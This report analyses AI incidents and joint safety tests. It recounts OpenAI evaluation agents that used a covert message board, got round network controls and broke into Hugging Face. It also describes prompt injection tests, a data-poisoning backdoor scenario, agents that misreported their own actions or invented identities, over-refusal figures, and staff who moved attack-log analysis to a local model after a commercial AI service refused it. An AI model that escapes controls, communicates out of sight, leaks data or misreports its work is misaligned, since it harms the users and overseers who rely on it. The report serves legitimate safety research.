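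OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team found an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package server went down, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the vulnerability to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

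Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on warnings. According to the technical report, the existence and significance of the message board were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" at the time of the July repairs. Other people at OpenAI had already seen it. The information did not pass between teams inside one company, much as the cloud provider's warning in the bank example went to the billing office.

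A rehearsal inside OpenAI might well have exposed this. The organisers could have given the on-call team the June alarm as an inject and asked who had the authority to stop the run, who needed to know, and what evidence would justify restarting it. OpenAI's new procedures cover roughly these questions. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also defining which teams must take part and who decides. The company says that its newer system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made this estimate after learning what kind of behaviour to look for.

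### Two investigations of the same break-in

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack, but that the company does not know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data.

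On 19 July, an alarm led OpenAI to start a separate investigation, and the next day it found Hugging Face login details. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account that appeared in both investigations. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the break-in.

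Neither company could have made the match alone. A joint exercise might have taught them to compare server names and account names at the first contact, and they could then have made it up to three days sooner. This depends on details that are not public, such as when Hugging Face found the server's name. The exercise would not have prevented the break-in, which was already over, but it might have led OpenAI to stop the evaluations earlier. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents were still gaining control of parts of the company's own infrastructure.

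Hugging Face had another problem that a live exercise could easily have found. Its staff first tried to use leading AI models, through commercial services, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. The services' safeguards worked as designed and blocked the requests, because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then finished the analysis with an open model on their own machines.

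Hugging Face could have discovered alone that the service would refuse to analyse attack logs, by submitting logs from an old attack. It could not have solved the problem alone, because only the provider can decide which defenders get an exception. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations wider access to its models for security work (OpenAI, 2026). A joint exercise with realistic logs could have led to the same arrangement before anyone needed it. In a tabletop exercise, someone would probably have said "we'll analyse the logs with AI" without discovering that the service would refuse.

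### Failures in ordinary service

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's models were giving worse answers. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in how it served the models, which it runs on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia. One fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. Another fault, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

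The third fault came closest to a failure between organisations. Google's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for its chips, contained a bug that could make a model drop the most likely next word. Anthropic had earlier added a workaround for a related symptom. It removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, and the removal exposed the bug.

Anthropic's usual evaluations did not detect the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had better evidence, but Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to their conversations. A day's exercise with Google would probably not have helped much. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as which other operations ran nearby, so finding it required many comparisons of the same model on different chips, which Anthropic could make alone.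 Anthropic responded by adopting more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve its users.

The developer and the host can also be different companies. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, publishes the parameters of its Kimi K2 models, so anyone with suitable computers can offer them as a service. In 2025, after complaints about how reliably K2 called software tools, Moonshot created the K2 Vendor Verifier. Moonshot sent the same requests to its own service and to other hosts, then compared how often each host's version called a tool when Moonshot's did, and whether the calls followed the required format. The hosts differed considerably. A badly formed call could stop a bank's agent from filing a customer's claim.

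Moonshot knew how the model should behave, and each host knew how it had configured its own serving software. A customer who chose the cheapest host might know neither. Moonshot could still find the differences with little more than ordinary customer access and a set of reference answers. A joint exercise would not have helped detect them, although Moonshot needed the hosts to fix them.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is a stronger reason to involve other organisations. It left about a third of the city's electricity customers without power and put out many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo says in its account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000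 junctions with dark signals that day. But they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

The vehicles had a rule for dark signals, and the remote staff could handle requests at the usual rate. The failure came from many vehicles making the same request at once, as with the ten banks that all telephone one card network. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the current size of its fleet.

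Waymo could have found the backlog without outside help. It knew how many vehicles it had, how often they sent confirmation requests and how many people were on duty, so it could have simulated a few hundred junctions with dark traffic lights. The city and the electricity company could have contributed what Waymo didn't know, such as which districts might lose power together, how long repairs would take and which streets the emergency services needed to keep clear. An exercise with all three might have shown that a taxi waiting cautiously at a junction, usually a minor delay, would be a serious obstruction during a power cut like this one.

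### How far the verdicts can be trusted

All these judgements benefit from hindsight. Trying to load a web page looks obvious now, but before the incidents it would have been one of many sensible precautions. It is also easy to design a joint exercise that would have caught the San Francisco backlog now that Waymo has explained the cause, but much harder to know whether the organisers would have chosen a power cut over a flood or a software failure.

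The cases are also a poor sample of failures in general. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and the first two victims it reached had noticed nothing, so there may well be similar incidents that nobody has looked for. The incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that involved Irregular should not count as three independent findings, because they came from the same evaluator and at least partly from the same scenario. A joint exercise can include only the parties that somebody thinks to invite, and nobody planning a test at Irregular would have invited the owner of an obscure website.

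Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose mistakes it describes. METR's report on OpenAI is the main independent check, but OpenAI set the report's scope and could redact non-public information. METR's researchers did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and almost everything they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore relies on OpenAI's own statements. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR argues that investigators need to interview staff, read complete transcripts and run the models themselves. Some of the verdicts below might change if investigators had that access.

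| Case | What someone did not know or act on | Cheapest check likely to expose it | What a joint exercise would probably add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | The test machines could reach the internet | Try to load a public web page before each test | Faster warnings to other developers |
| AISI's test with internet access | The agents had no rules for using the internet | Go through the rules with the developers beforehand | Practice in stopping the test and notifying developers |
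| OpenAI's missed warnings | Agents were communicating and getting around network controls | Rehearse the alarm inside OpenAI and attack the package server | Advice from JFrog on what its product could keep separate |
| The match between OpenAI's and Hugging Face's evidence | Both were investigating the same break-in | None that one party could make alone | A match perhaps a few days earlier |
| Hugging Face's blocked analysis | Commercial AI services would refuse the attack logs | Submit logs from an old attack | Emergency access agreed in advance |
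| Anthropic's serving faults | Answers had become worse on some servers | Compare answers continuously across the live systems | Very little |
| Hosts of Kimi K2 | Tool calls differed from one host to another | Send every host the same requests | Little for detection, some help with repairs |
| Waymo in the power cut | Remote staff could not keep up with simultaneous requests | Simulate a large number of dark junctions | The effects on traffic and emergency services |

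## What have joint technical tests of AI systems found?

Since late 2024, government institutes and a few companies have published tests in which several organisations ran the same AI models or examined the same output. Most of these tests come from the international network of government AI safety institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

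Joint technical tests resemble single-party testing more than their name suggests, because only public evaluators took part in the network's three exercises and in a later test by Korea and Singapore. The reports describe no role for the companies that made the models, organisations that use them, or cloud providers. No organisation's staff had to respond to a failure. The tests therefore mainly show what a second evaluator adds.

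Some results concern the models, such as how often an agent reveals a password. Others concern the test methods, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers as wrong. A second evaluator helped mostly with the methods.

| Test | Who ran the models | Models | What they ran | Kinds of party absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks | Developer, deployer, infrastructure provider |
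| Second network exercise, February 2025 (languages) | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia in one language each | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Developer, deployer, infrastructure provider |
| Third network exercise, July 2025 (leakage and fraud) | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Two, unnamed | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Developer, deployer, infrastructure provider |
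| Third network exercise, July 2025 (cybersecurity) | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two, unnamed | 119 hacking tasks, ten attempts at each | Developer, deployer, infrastructure provider |
| Korea-Singapore test, 2026 | Both institutes | Three, unnamed | 12 scenarios, ten runs of each | Developer, deployer, infrastructure provider |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each developer | The other's released models | Each developer's own safety tests | Deployer, infrastructure provider |
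| Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, 2025 | Deployers and testing firms | Applications built on AI models | Tests chosen for each application | Developer, infrastructure provider |

### A wrong score that looked plausible

In the 2024 pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school mathematics problems. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, while the UK measured 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the test software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long a reply it allowed. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

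Singapore's team could have found the fault alone by reading its logs, but a score of 89.9% doesn't look like a mistake, so the team had little reason to check until two other teams got higher scores. Comparing the score with already published ones might have raised the same suspicion with less work. The case is still a real, if modest, example of a second party exposing an error.

On a reading test, the teams deliberately instructed the model in different ways. The US institute asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. A score therefore partly depends on how hard the testers worked to get good answers. A bank that writes hasty instructions for its dispute agent may get much worse results than the developer published for the same model.

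### What local reviewers noticed

The second exercise had a strand on cybersecurity and one on languages. For the language strand, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts into nine languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules. Singapore ran the main tests, and speakers of each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant. Australia also drew on researchers from five outside organisations, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

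On average, the reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, however, English answers scored lower than those in the best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Both models are now old, and the results come from a single run in each language, so the figures matter less than what the reviewers noticed.

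Canada's institute judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land*. But the poem's copyright expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so helping was legal. Running the prompt repeatedly would not have exposed this problem. Someone who knew Canadian copyright law had to read the prompt, but that person did not need to run the model or attend an exercise.

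### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran two models on 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. The models were a larger one with private parameters (Model A) and a smaller one with public parameters (Model B). At one run per task, language and model, this comes to about 2,800 runs. The tools were simulations, so the agents could not send real money or email.

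In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as another person's chat history, and the agent was supposed to refuse. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's data or money to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. A third group was harmless but easy to mishandle. For example, a user might ask the agent to post a batch of messages from a file without realising that one of them includes a password.

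Averaged over the nine languages, Model A passed 46% of the tasks and Model B 23%. Even in its best language, Model A passed about 57%. In the second exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best results for some kinds of harm were around 99%. Seah and colleagues take the drop from the second exercise as a tentative sign that agents are harder to make safe, but they warn that the models, topics and amount of data also changed.

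They may be right, but a failed task was not always an unsafe one. The institutes also recorded a failure when the agent refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. In English, such failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore doesn't distinguish dangerous agents from useless ones, which a bank would need to fix in different ways.

An agent can look safer because it is less capable. On the leakage tasks, Model B passed 8 percentage points more often in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute analysed the Farsi runs and found that the agents often failed to operate the translated tools. When agents complied with a harmful request, they tended to complete the whole task in English but only part of it in Farsi. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

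The agents had few safeguards because the institutes wanted to see their basic behaviour. A deployer would normally add more, and could get quite different results. The Canadian team tried adding one, a small model that checks each request for signs of harm. It flagged all the Farsi prompts about fraud and 96.5% of those about leakage. But many of the leakage tasks began with a harmless request, so the filter would also have blocked a lot of legitimate work.

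A few agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation. The reviewers counted at least two such runs in English for Model A and five for Model B. In one task, an agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US Social Security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations responsibly". The institutes blamed much of this, but not all, on unrealistic tools.

### Can another model do the marking?

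Reading thousands of transcripts takes a long time, so the institutes also used other language models to judge the results and compared their verdicts with those of human reviewers. In the second exercise, the judge model's verdicts differed from the reviewers' on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The judge model often accepted an answer because it opened with a warning. For example, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The tested model's answer recommended getting legal advice but also explained what the test required. The judge model accepted this answer, but the human reviewer thought it encouraged the user to go ahead.

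Agents were harder to mark. The third exercise used two judges, and the UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* puts their average disagreement with human reviewers at about 23% and 28%, rising to 41% for the worst combination of judge and language. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. They were usually more lenient than the human reviewers, but stricter in Mandarin.

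Part of the problem was the instructions. Singapore had asked the judges to work out whether the user's request was malicious before they marked the agent's response. France's institute pointed out that the testers already knew this, and wrote new instructions without that step. The change seems sensible, because the judges had mistaken a request to transfer money out of stolen accounts for a harmless one. But France tried the new instructions only as a proof of concept and on a different model, so it is unclear how many disagreements they would remove.

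The human verdicts were not always reliable either. Reviewers disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. Some marked a difficult case "not applicable", while others made themselves choose pass or fail. A bank and a developer could easily disagree in the same way about whether the dispute agent may tell a customer why it suspects fraud. Seah and colleagues recommend settling ambiguous cases before the test. A second party helps with this, but a meeting would probably be enough.

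### Faults in the hacking tests

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open models on 119 capture-the-flag tasks from two public collections, with ten attempts per task. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts on the easier collection and Model F in 57%. On the harder collection, they succeeded in about 11% and 8%.

The institutes then changed one setting at a time, and most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process before it had to stop produced almost no extra successes. When the testers removed the agents' tool for running Python programs, the agents generally ran the programs from the command line instead.

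Repeating the attempts was more informative. In the easier collection, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 57% of the tasks, and Model E did so for 49%. A single run would therefore give a poor idea of what the agent could do on about half the tasks. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

The transcripts also exposed faults in the tests. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent needed a file from the internet that the test computer couldn't reach. Trying the connection beforehand would have exposed this mistake, as it would have exposed the unintended open connection at Irregular.

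A crude keyword search suggested that problems of this kind were present in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have found a way around them, but the institutes may still have underestimated what the models could do. A developer or deployer that relied on the scores could then believe an agent was less dangerous than it was.

It is unclear whether finding these faults required several institutes. They divided the transcripts to save time, so one institute with enough staff could have read them all. The extra readers also missed an error in the report. In the detailed results, Model E does worse at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, and Model F hardly changes. Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their key findings, and the UK institute's summary repeats the mistake.

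### The same scenarios on two test systems

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 scenarios that the Korean and Singaporean institutes wrote together and then ran separately, each with its own software. This design makes a second party more valuable. Three models attempted every scenario ten times on each institute's software, for a total of 720 runs. Nobody attacked the agents, which did routine work, such as welcoming a new employee or handling a refund, with private data in the files they had to use.

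The institutes scored correctness and safety separately, because an agent can complete a task correctly and still reveal private information. They broke each task into yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email contained a password. If an agent never sent the email, they left that criterion out of its safety score, so that failing to start the task didn't raise the score.

No model was fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. Across the three models, 29% of completed runs on Singapore's system and 24% on Korea's met every criterion. Most of the other runs missed only a few criteria. In one scenario, an insistent customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and price. On Singapore's system, Models A and C handled the delivery query correctly every time but never met all the safety criteria.

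A refund scenario was closer to the work of the bank's dispute agent. The agent being tested found that the customer was on a watchlist and noted that it should not reveal this. It then sent the customer a message containing the watchlist status and risk level, but recorded that it had kept them private. In another scenario, an agent pressed the button to pay for a flight, claimed to see a confirmation that had never appeared, and then added two flights to a real online calendar. A bank that relied on an agent's own account of its work would have missed both mistakes.

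The Singaporean and Korean teams both found that Model B was the safest. On the six scenarios Singapore contributed, it met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60. The result is more convincing because the two teams built their software separately.

The Singapore and Korea results agreed much less on correctness. On the same six scenarios, Model B was fully correct in 58% of Singapore's runs, more than either of the other models. On Korea's system, it was fully correct in only 35%, fewer than either of the others, though it still met the largest share of individual criteria. A deployer choosing the model with the most fully correct runs would have picked a different one depending on which results it used.

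An earlier round had produced a larger gap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that the best model was fully correct and safe in 39% of Singapore's runs and 8% of Korea's. It attributes the difference to the set-up of the tests and the software around the agents. The institutes refined their tests before the later round, but they also changed some of the models, so the refinements may not fully explain why the gap shrank.

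Several differences remained. In Singapore's software, the agent and a simulated customer took turns speaking, while in Korea's the agent had to call a tool to ask the customer anything. Korea also connected some agents to live services, such as a real workspace on the messaging service Slack, where Singapore used local imitations. The institutes also limited the length of a run differently. They did not measure the effect of each difference separately.

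The two teams measured different levels of performance even though they had shared their scenarios, scoring criteria and judge model. A bank should expect at least as much difference between the developer's results and its own, because its software and customers will differ more. There is good reason to involve a second team, because one institute building both test systems would probably have made many of the same choices twice.

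### Who designed the tests and who ran the models

A second party can find more if it can run the model itself. Someone who only reads transcripts can notice a bad translation or a lenient judge, but can't change a setting and try again. Adan and colleagues compiled 29 records of the role each institute had in each of the network's three exercises, to see which institutes could run the models themselves.

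In eight of the records, the institute led an exercise or one of its strands and also ran models. In five more, the institute ran models without leading. In nine, it contributed in other ways, such as translating prompts, reviewing answers, analysing results or writing tasks. The remaining seven records, all from the pilot, have no documented role; the pilot's report names only the three leaders.

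Singapore and the UK led and ran models in all three exercises. Australia ran models in two. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs in any, so national wealth alone doesn't explain which countries ran models. For the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, some of which involved the mobile payment service M-Pesa. The tasks added local knowledge that the other institutes may not have had, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instructions.

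Kenya could review the results in Kiswahili, one of the three languages that the automated judges graded least accurately, but it had no recorded part in running the judges. The other two languages were Hindi and Telugu, and no Indian institute took part. Adan and colleagues say their records can't show whether this division of control caused the errors, or whether Kenya and Canada had wanted to run models. The published reports may also leave out some of the smaller participants' work. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least part of the test.

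Commercial parties could easily end up with a similar division of labour. If the developer runs the dispute agent and sends the bank transcripts, the bank can object to what it reads but can't find out what would have happened with its own refund limit or customer records.

### Tests that included companies

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own Claude models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude often declined to answer factual questions, up to 70% of them on some tests, but gave fewer false answers. A competitor is likely to have different tests and blind spots, so such an exchange can expose weaknesses that a developer has missed. But the models were already on sale, and neither company tested them in a customer's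 working system.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms, which examined whole applications rather than models alone. The organisers advised deployers to choose tests that fit their own use, and not to expect ready-made test data to suit them. This approach is much closer to what a bank needs before it gives an agent access to customers' accounts. But the pairs did not include the developers of the underlying models or the infrastructure providers.

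Developers took part in one of these efforts and deployers in the other, so the two groups did not test a system together. Infrastructure providers took part in neither. Probably none of the tests described here would have revealed that the dispute agent files a second claim after the cloud provider restarts it.

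## What have rehearsals of the response to an incident found?

Governments and companies have also rehearsed what they would do after an AI system failed or was attacked. Most of these rehearsals were tabletop exercises, in which no AI system ran. Participants have included developers, cloud providers, organisations that use AI, ministries and armed forces. In the joint technical tests, by contrast, the models ran but the companies responsible for them mostly did not take part.

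The published findings mostly concern missing agreements. Participants had to work out whom to call, when an incident becomes an emergency, and which company is responsible for which part of a system. A single rehearsal can expose these gaps, but whether anyone closed them afterwards is much harder to establish because few organisers report on it.

### Two American exercises and a playbook

CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024, at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 specialists took part. CISA's announcement lists the FBI, the National Security Agency and thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Nvidia. The participants worked through an attack on a system that used AI and discussed how they would share information with one another. CISA kept the details of the attack secret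 at the time, as organisers usually do, and later published the scenario.

For the second exercise, CISA brought in operators of critical infrastructure that were adding AI to their operations. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, hosted it that September, and the scenario concerned financial services. The participants also tried out a draft of CISA's playbook for AI incidents. This exercise may well have brought together developers, deployers and infrastructure providers, which none of the joint technical tests did. But the participants were discussing an invented incident and had no particular system to approve or reject.

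Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the first exercise helped the agency learn whom to contact at the companies, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. This is the clearest result, but a modest one, because the participants could have compiled a list of names by email with much less effort. An exercise can also reveal that a person on the list has no power to decide anything, but CISA has not said whether this one did.

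CISA published the playbook in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. CISA says that about 150 specialists from the two exercises helped to shape the text. Testing a draft on the people who would have to use it was sensible, but CISA did not say which parts of the draft failed, which makes it harder to judge what the second exercise contributed.

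In *Thoughts*, a blog post about the CISA exercise, the participant josephtlucas doubts that missing channels are the main problem and suggests that companies may keep quiet because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits. A large group of partners can include a company's customers, suppliers and competitors, so if the developer of the bank's dispute agent reported a flaw to such a group, it could be telling its buyers and rivals. The post calls for much narrower rules about who tells what to whom. It also questions whether AI incidents need their own procedures, since banks and hospitals already have ways of handling computer failures.

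No third exercise in the series appears to have taken place. CISA still listed only two in September 2025. The agency has broader exercises under way. In October 2026, its acting director said that it would soon launch a tabletop programme to help infrastructure operators isolate damaged systems and restore service, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. The programme covers all kinds of cyberattack. CISA had also scheduled the tenth Cyber Storm, its large national exercise with companies and all levels of government, for autumn 2026.

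The Pentagon discussion of April 2026, which brought executives from developers and cloud providers together with the US Army, was at least as much a search for technology as a rehearsal. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could help it defend its networks against an enemy whose attacks adapted faster than people could respond, and it hoped to begin trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days. The head of Army Cyber Command took away 19 items for reflection and improvement, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, but the announcement doesn't list them.

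The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a rough test of how well the CISA exercises carried over into practice. OpenAI had taken part in the first exercise two years earlier, but it and Hugging Face took three days from their first contact to discover that they were investigating the same event. The delay does not prove that the exercise failed, because OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and Hugging Face is not among the participants that CISA named. It is also unclear whether either company consulted the playbook. Still, contact details are of limited use unless the caller knows which server names and accounts to compare.

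### A compromised supplier in Paris

The best-documented exercise took place in Paris on 11 February 2025, during an international summit on AI. ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency, organised it with Campus Cyber, a centre for the French security industry. ANSSI's after-action report, *AI & Cyber* (2025), records 200 professionals from more than 70 companies, and 50 facilitators and observers. The participants included makers of AI systems and security specialists, two groups that ANSSI thought did not cooperate enough.

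The scenario is useful because one company's weakness causes failures at two others. ANSSI's *AI & CYBER* (2025), the briefing for facilitators, describes a fictional AI supplier with two products. The first, an office assistant that summarises email and searches documents, relies on an open-source model. Researchers find and publish a weakness in the model. Criminals then use prompt injection to extract confidential information from several companies that use the assistant, including the fictional financial firm NovaTrade Capital.

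The second product is a model that the supplier adapts to each customer's needs. Before the exercise begins, attackers working for a foreign state have entered the supplier's network and tampered with the model's training data. An airport installs the model to analyse footage from its security cameras. The model works normally until a symbol the attackers chose as a trigger appears in the footage. It then behaves erratically and raises a false alarm, and the airport evacuates its passengers.

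The airport can see that the camera system is behaving strangely, but the supplier has the training data and the traces of the intrusion. An acceptance test at the airport would almost certainly have missed the fault, since nobody there knew the symbol. The supplier could have found it without a joint exercise, by discovering the intrusion or checking its data. But an airport with a terminal full of people has to decide within minutes whether to trust the alarm, and the supplier may be the only party that can help.

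The participants discussed the scenario using eleven guiding questions, and the report groups their concerns into eight issues. Several of these also arose in the incidents of 2026. AI systems may not keep the records that investigators need to work out why a model behaved as it did. Companies know little about weaknesses in AI models and seldom share what they know. The participants also wanted public warnings that data scientists can understand, and they wanted security staff and the people who run AI systems to share information with each other. OpenAI had much the same problem with sharing information in May and June 2026, when some of its staff knew about the agents' message board but the people in charge of responding to incidents did not.

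Another issue was how to divide responsibility between companies that supply AI and companies that use it, particularly when something goes wrong. The report recommends that suppliers provide the security needed to protect their customers, and that customers take reasonable care and check what they are using. Both recommendations are sound, but they don't settle who is responsible for what. In the bank's case, the developer and the bank could each accept them and still assume that the other deletes the card numbers from customers' letters. In an exercise between two particular companies, they could go through the safeguards and agree who is responsible for each one, which 70 companies could hardly do in a meeting.

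The report's recommendations are not binding on the participants or the organisers. Its key figures include 57 press articles about the exercise, but no measure of how well anyone responded. ANSSI presents the discussion as the essential result, which is reasonable for an event meant to introduce two professions to each other, but a bank cannot learn from that discussion whether its own staff and suppliers are ready.

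The most lasting product may be the exercise kit, which ANSSI has published in English for anyone to use. A bank could replace the airport with its own dispute department and repeat the exercise with its actual supplier. The participants also recommended two steps that a bank can take without waiting for an exercise: releasing a limited version of an AI system for security testing before deploying it widely, and listing in its business continuity plans which critical operations depend on AI.

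### Where officials got stuck

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises that RAND Europe, a research institute, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND developed them with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research centre. In each exercise, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members facing a crisis. Developers, deployers and infrastructure providers appeared in the scenario but did not take part.

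The scenario had two turns. In the first, criminals used a powerful AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed the company that made it, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset. But the government could at least put pressure on the company. The second turn introduced a competing model with the same abilities and few safeguards. Anyone could download its parameters and run it, so the government no longer had a company to put pressure on, and the model was much harder to monitor or restrict.

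The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine, if severe, wave of crime, when they should have been responding. They had no agreed threshold for calling it a crisis. They had no baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they could not decide what to protect first. Negotiations with other countries moved too slowly to help. The officials also had not settled whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

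Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, reviews of national cyberdefences, independent experts who could evaluate AI models, and a regular flow of information from developers to government. They also found that specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a general warning or silence. Governments could use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

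Nobody scripted the argument about whether the attacks amounted to a crisis, so it is evidence of how senior officials behave without an agreed threshold. The finding that officials depend on the developer's account of a model is weaker, because the scenario gave them no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT. That finding may well be right, and METR's limited access to OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face break-in supports it better than the exercise does.

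The three sessions also shared a scenario and a method, so they are less independent than three separate exercises would be. Repeating a scenario does have advantages, though. RAND's American researchers did this in a series about advanced AI, and *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) summarises four runs of one scenario in which participants acted as the US president's senior security advisers. If four groups all get stuck at the same point, the cause is unlikely to be an indecisive chair in one group, but it could still be a badly written scenario.

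The bank also needs a threshold. Two duplicate claims in a morning might be a customer's mistake, while two hundred probably mean that the agent should stop. The dispute manager has to suspend the agent and call the developer at some point between the two, and she will do it faster if the parties have already agreed on a number. They can choose the number in a meeting, then use a rehearsal to test whether she gets the count in time and is willing to stop a profitable service because of it.

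FDD (2026), a policy brief from a Washington research institute, cites an observer of a NATO exercise in Poland who thought the teams fell short of the coordination a real crisis would need. Ministries worked "beside each other but not with each other" and did not always agree on what to tell the public. Participants also had trouble coordinating across time zones, since some were in Poland and others joined from their own countries.

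Those difficulties were real, even though the crisis was invented, because the participants had to reach one another from different places. People sitting around one table can settle a question just by asking each other. A tabletop exercise for the dispute agent would be more realistic, at almost no extra cost, if the developer's engineers took part from California and the bank's staff from London.

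### Plans made in late 2026

The Indian Express reports that G7 finance ministries and central banks will use the tabletop exercises they agreed on in October 2026 to revise their crisis manuals, and may invite private financial institutions, depending on the scenario. LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a *Financial Times* report, adds that the scenarios could include an attack on infrastructure connected with AI and an attack by criminals using AI.

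Comparing tabletop exercises to flight simulators makes the exercises sound more realistic than they are. A simulator responds to what the pilot does, usually in a way that engineers have checked against a real aircraft, whereas a facilitator decides what happens next in a tabletop exercise. The G7 exercises could still reveal faults in the manuals, such as two central banks each expecting the other to make the first announcement.

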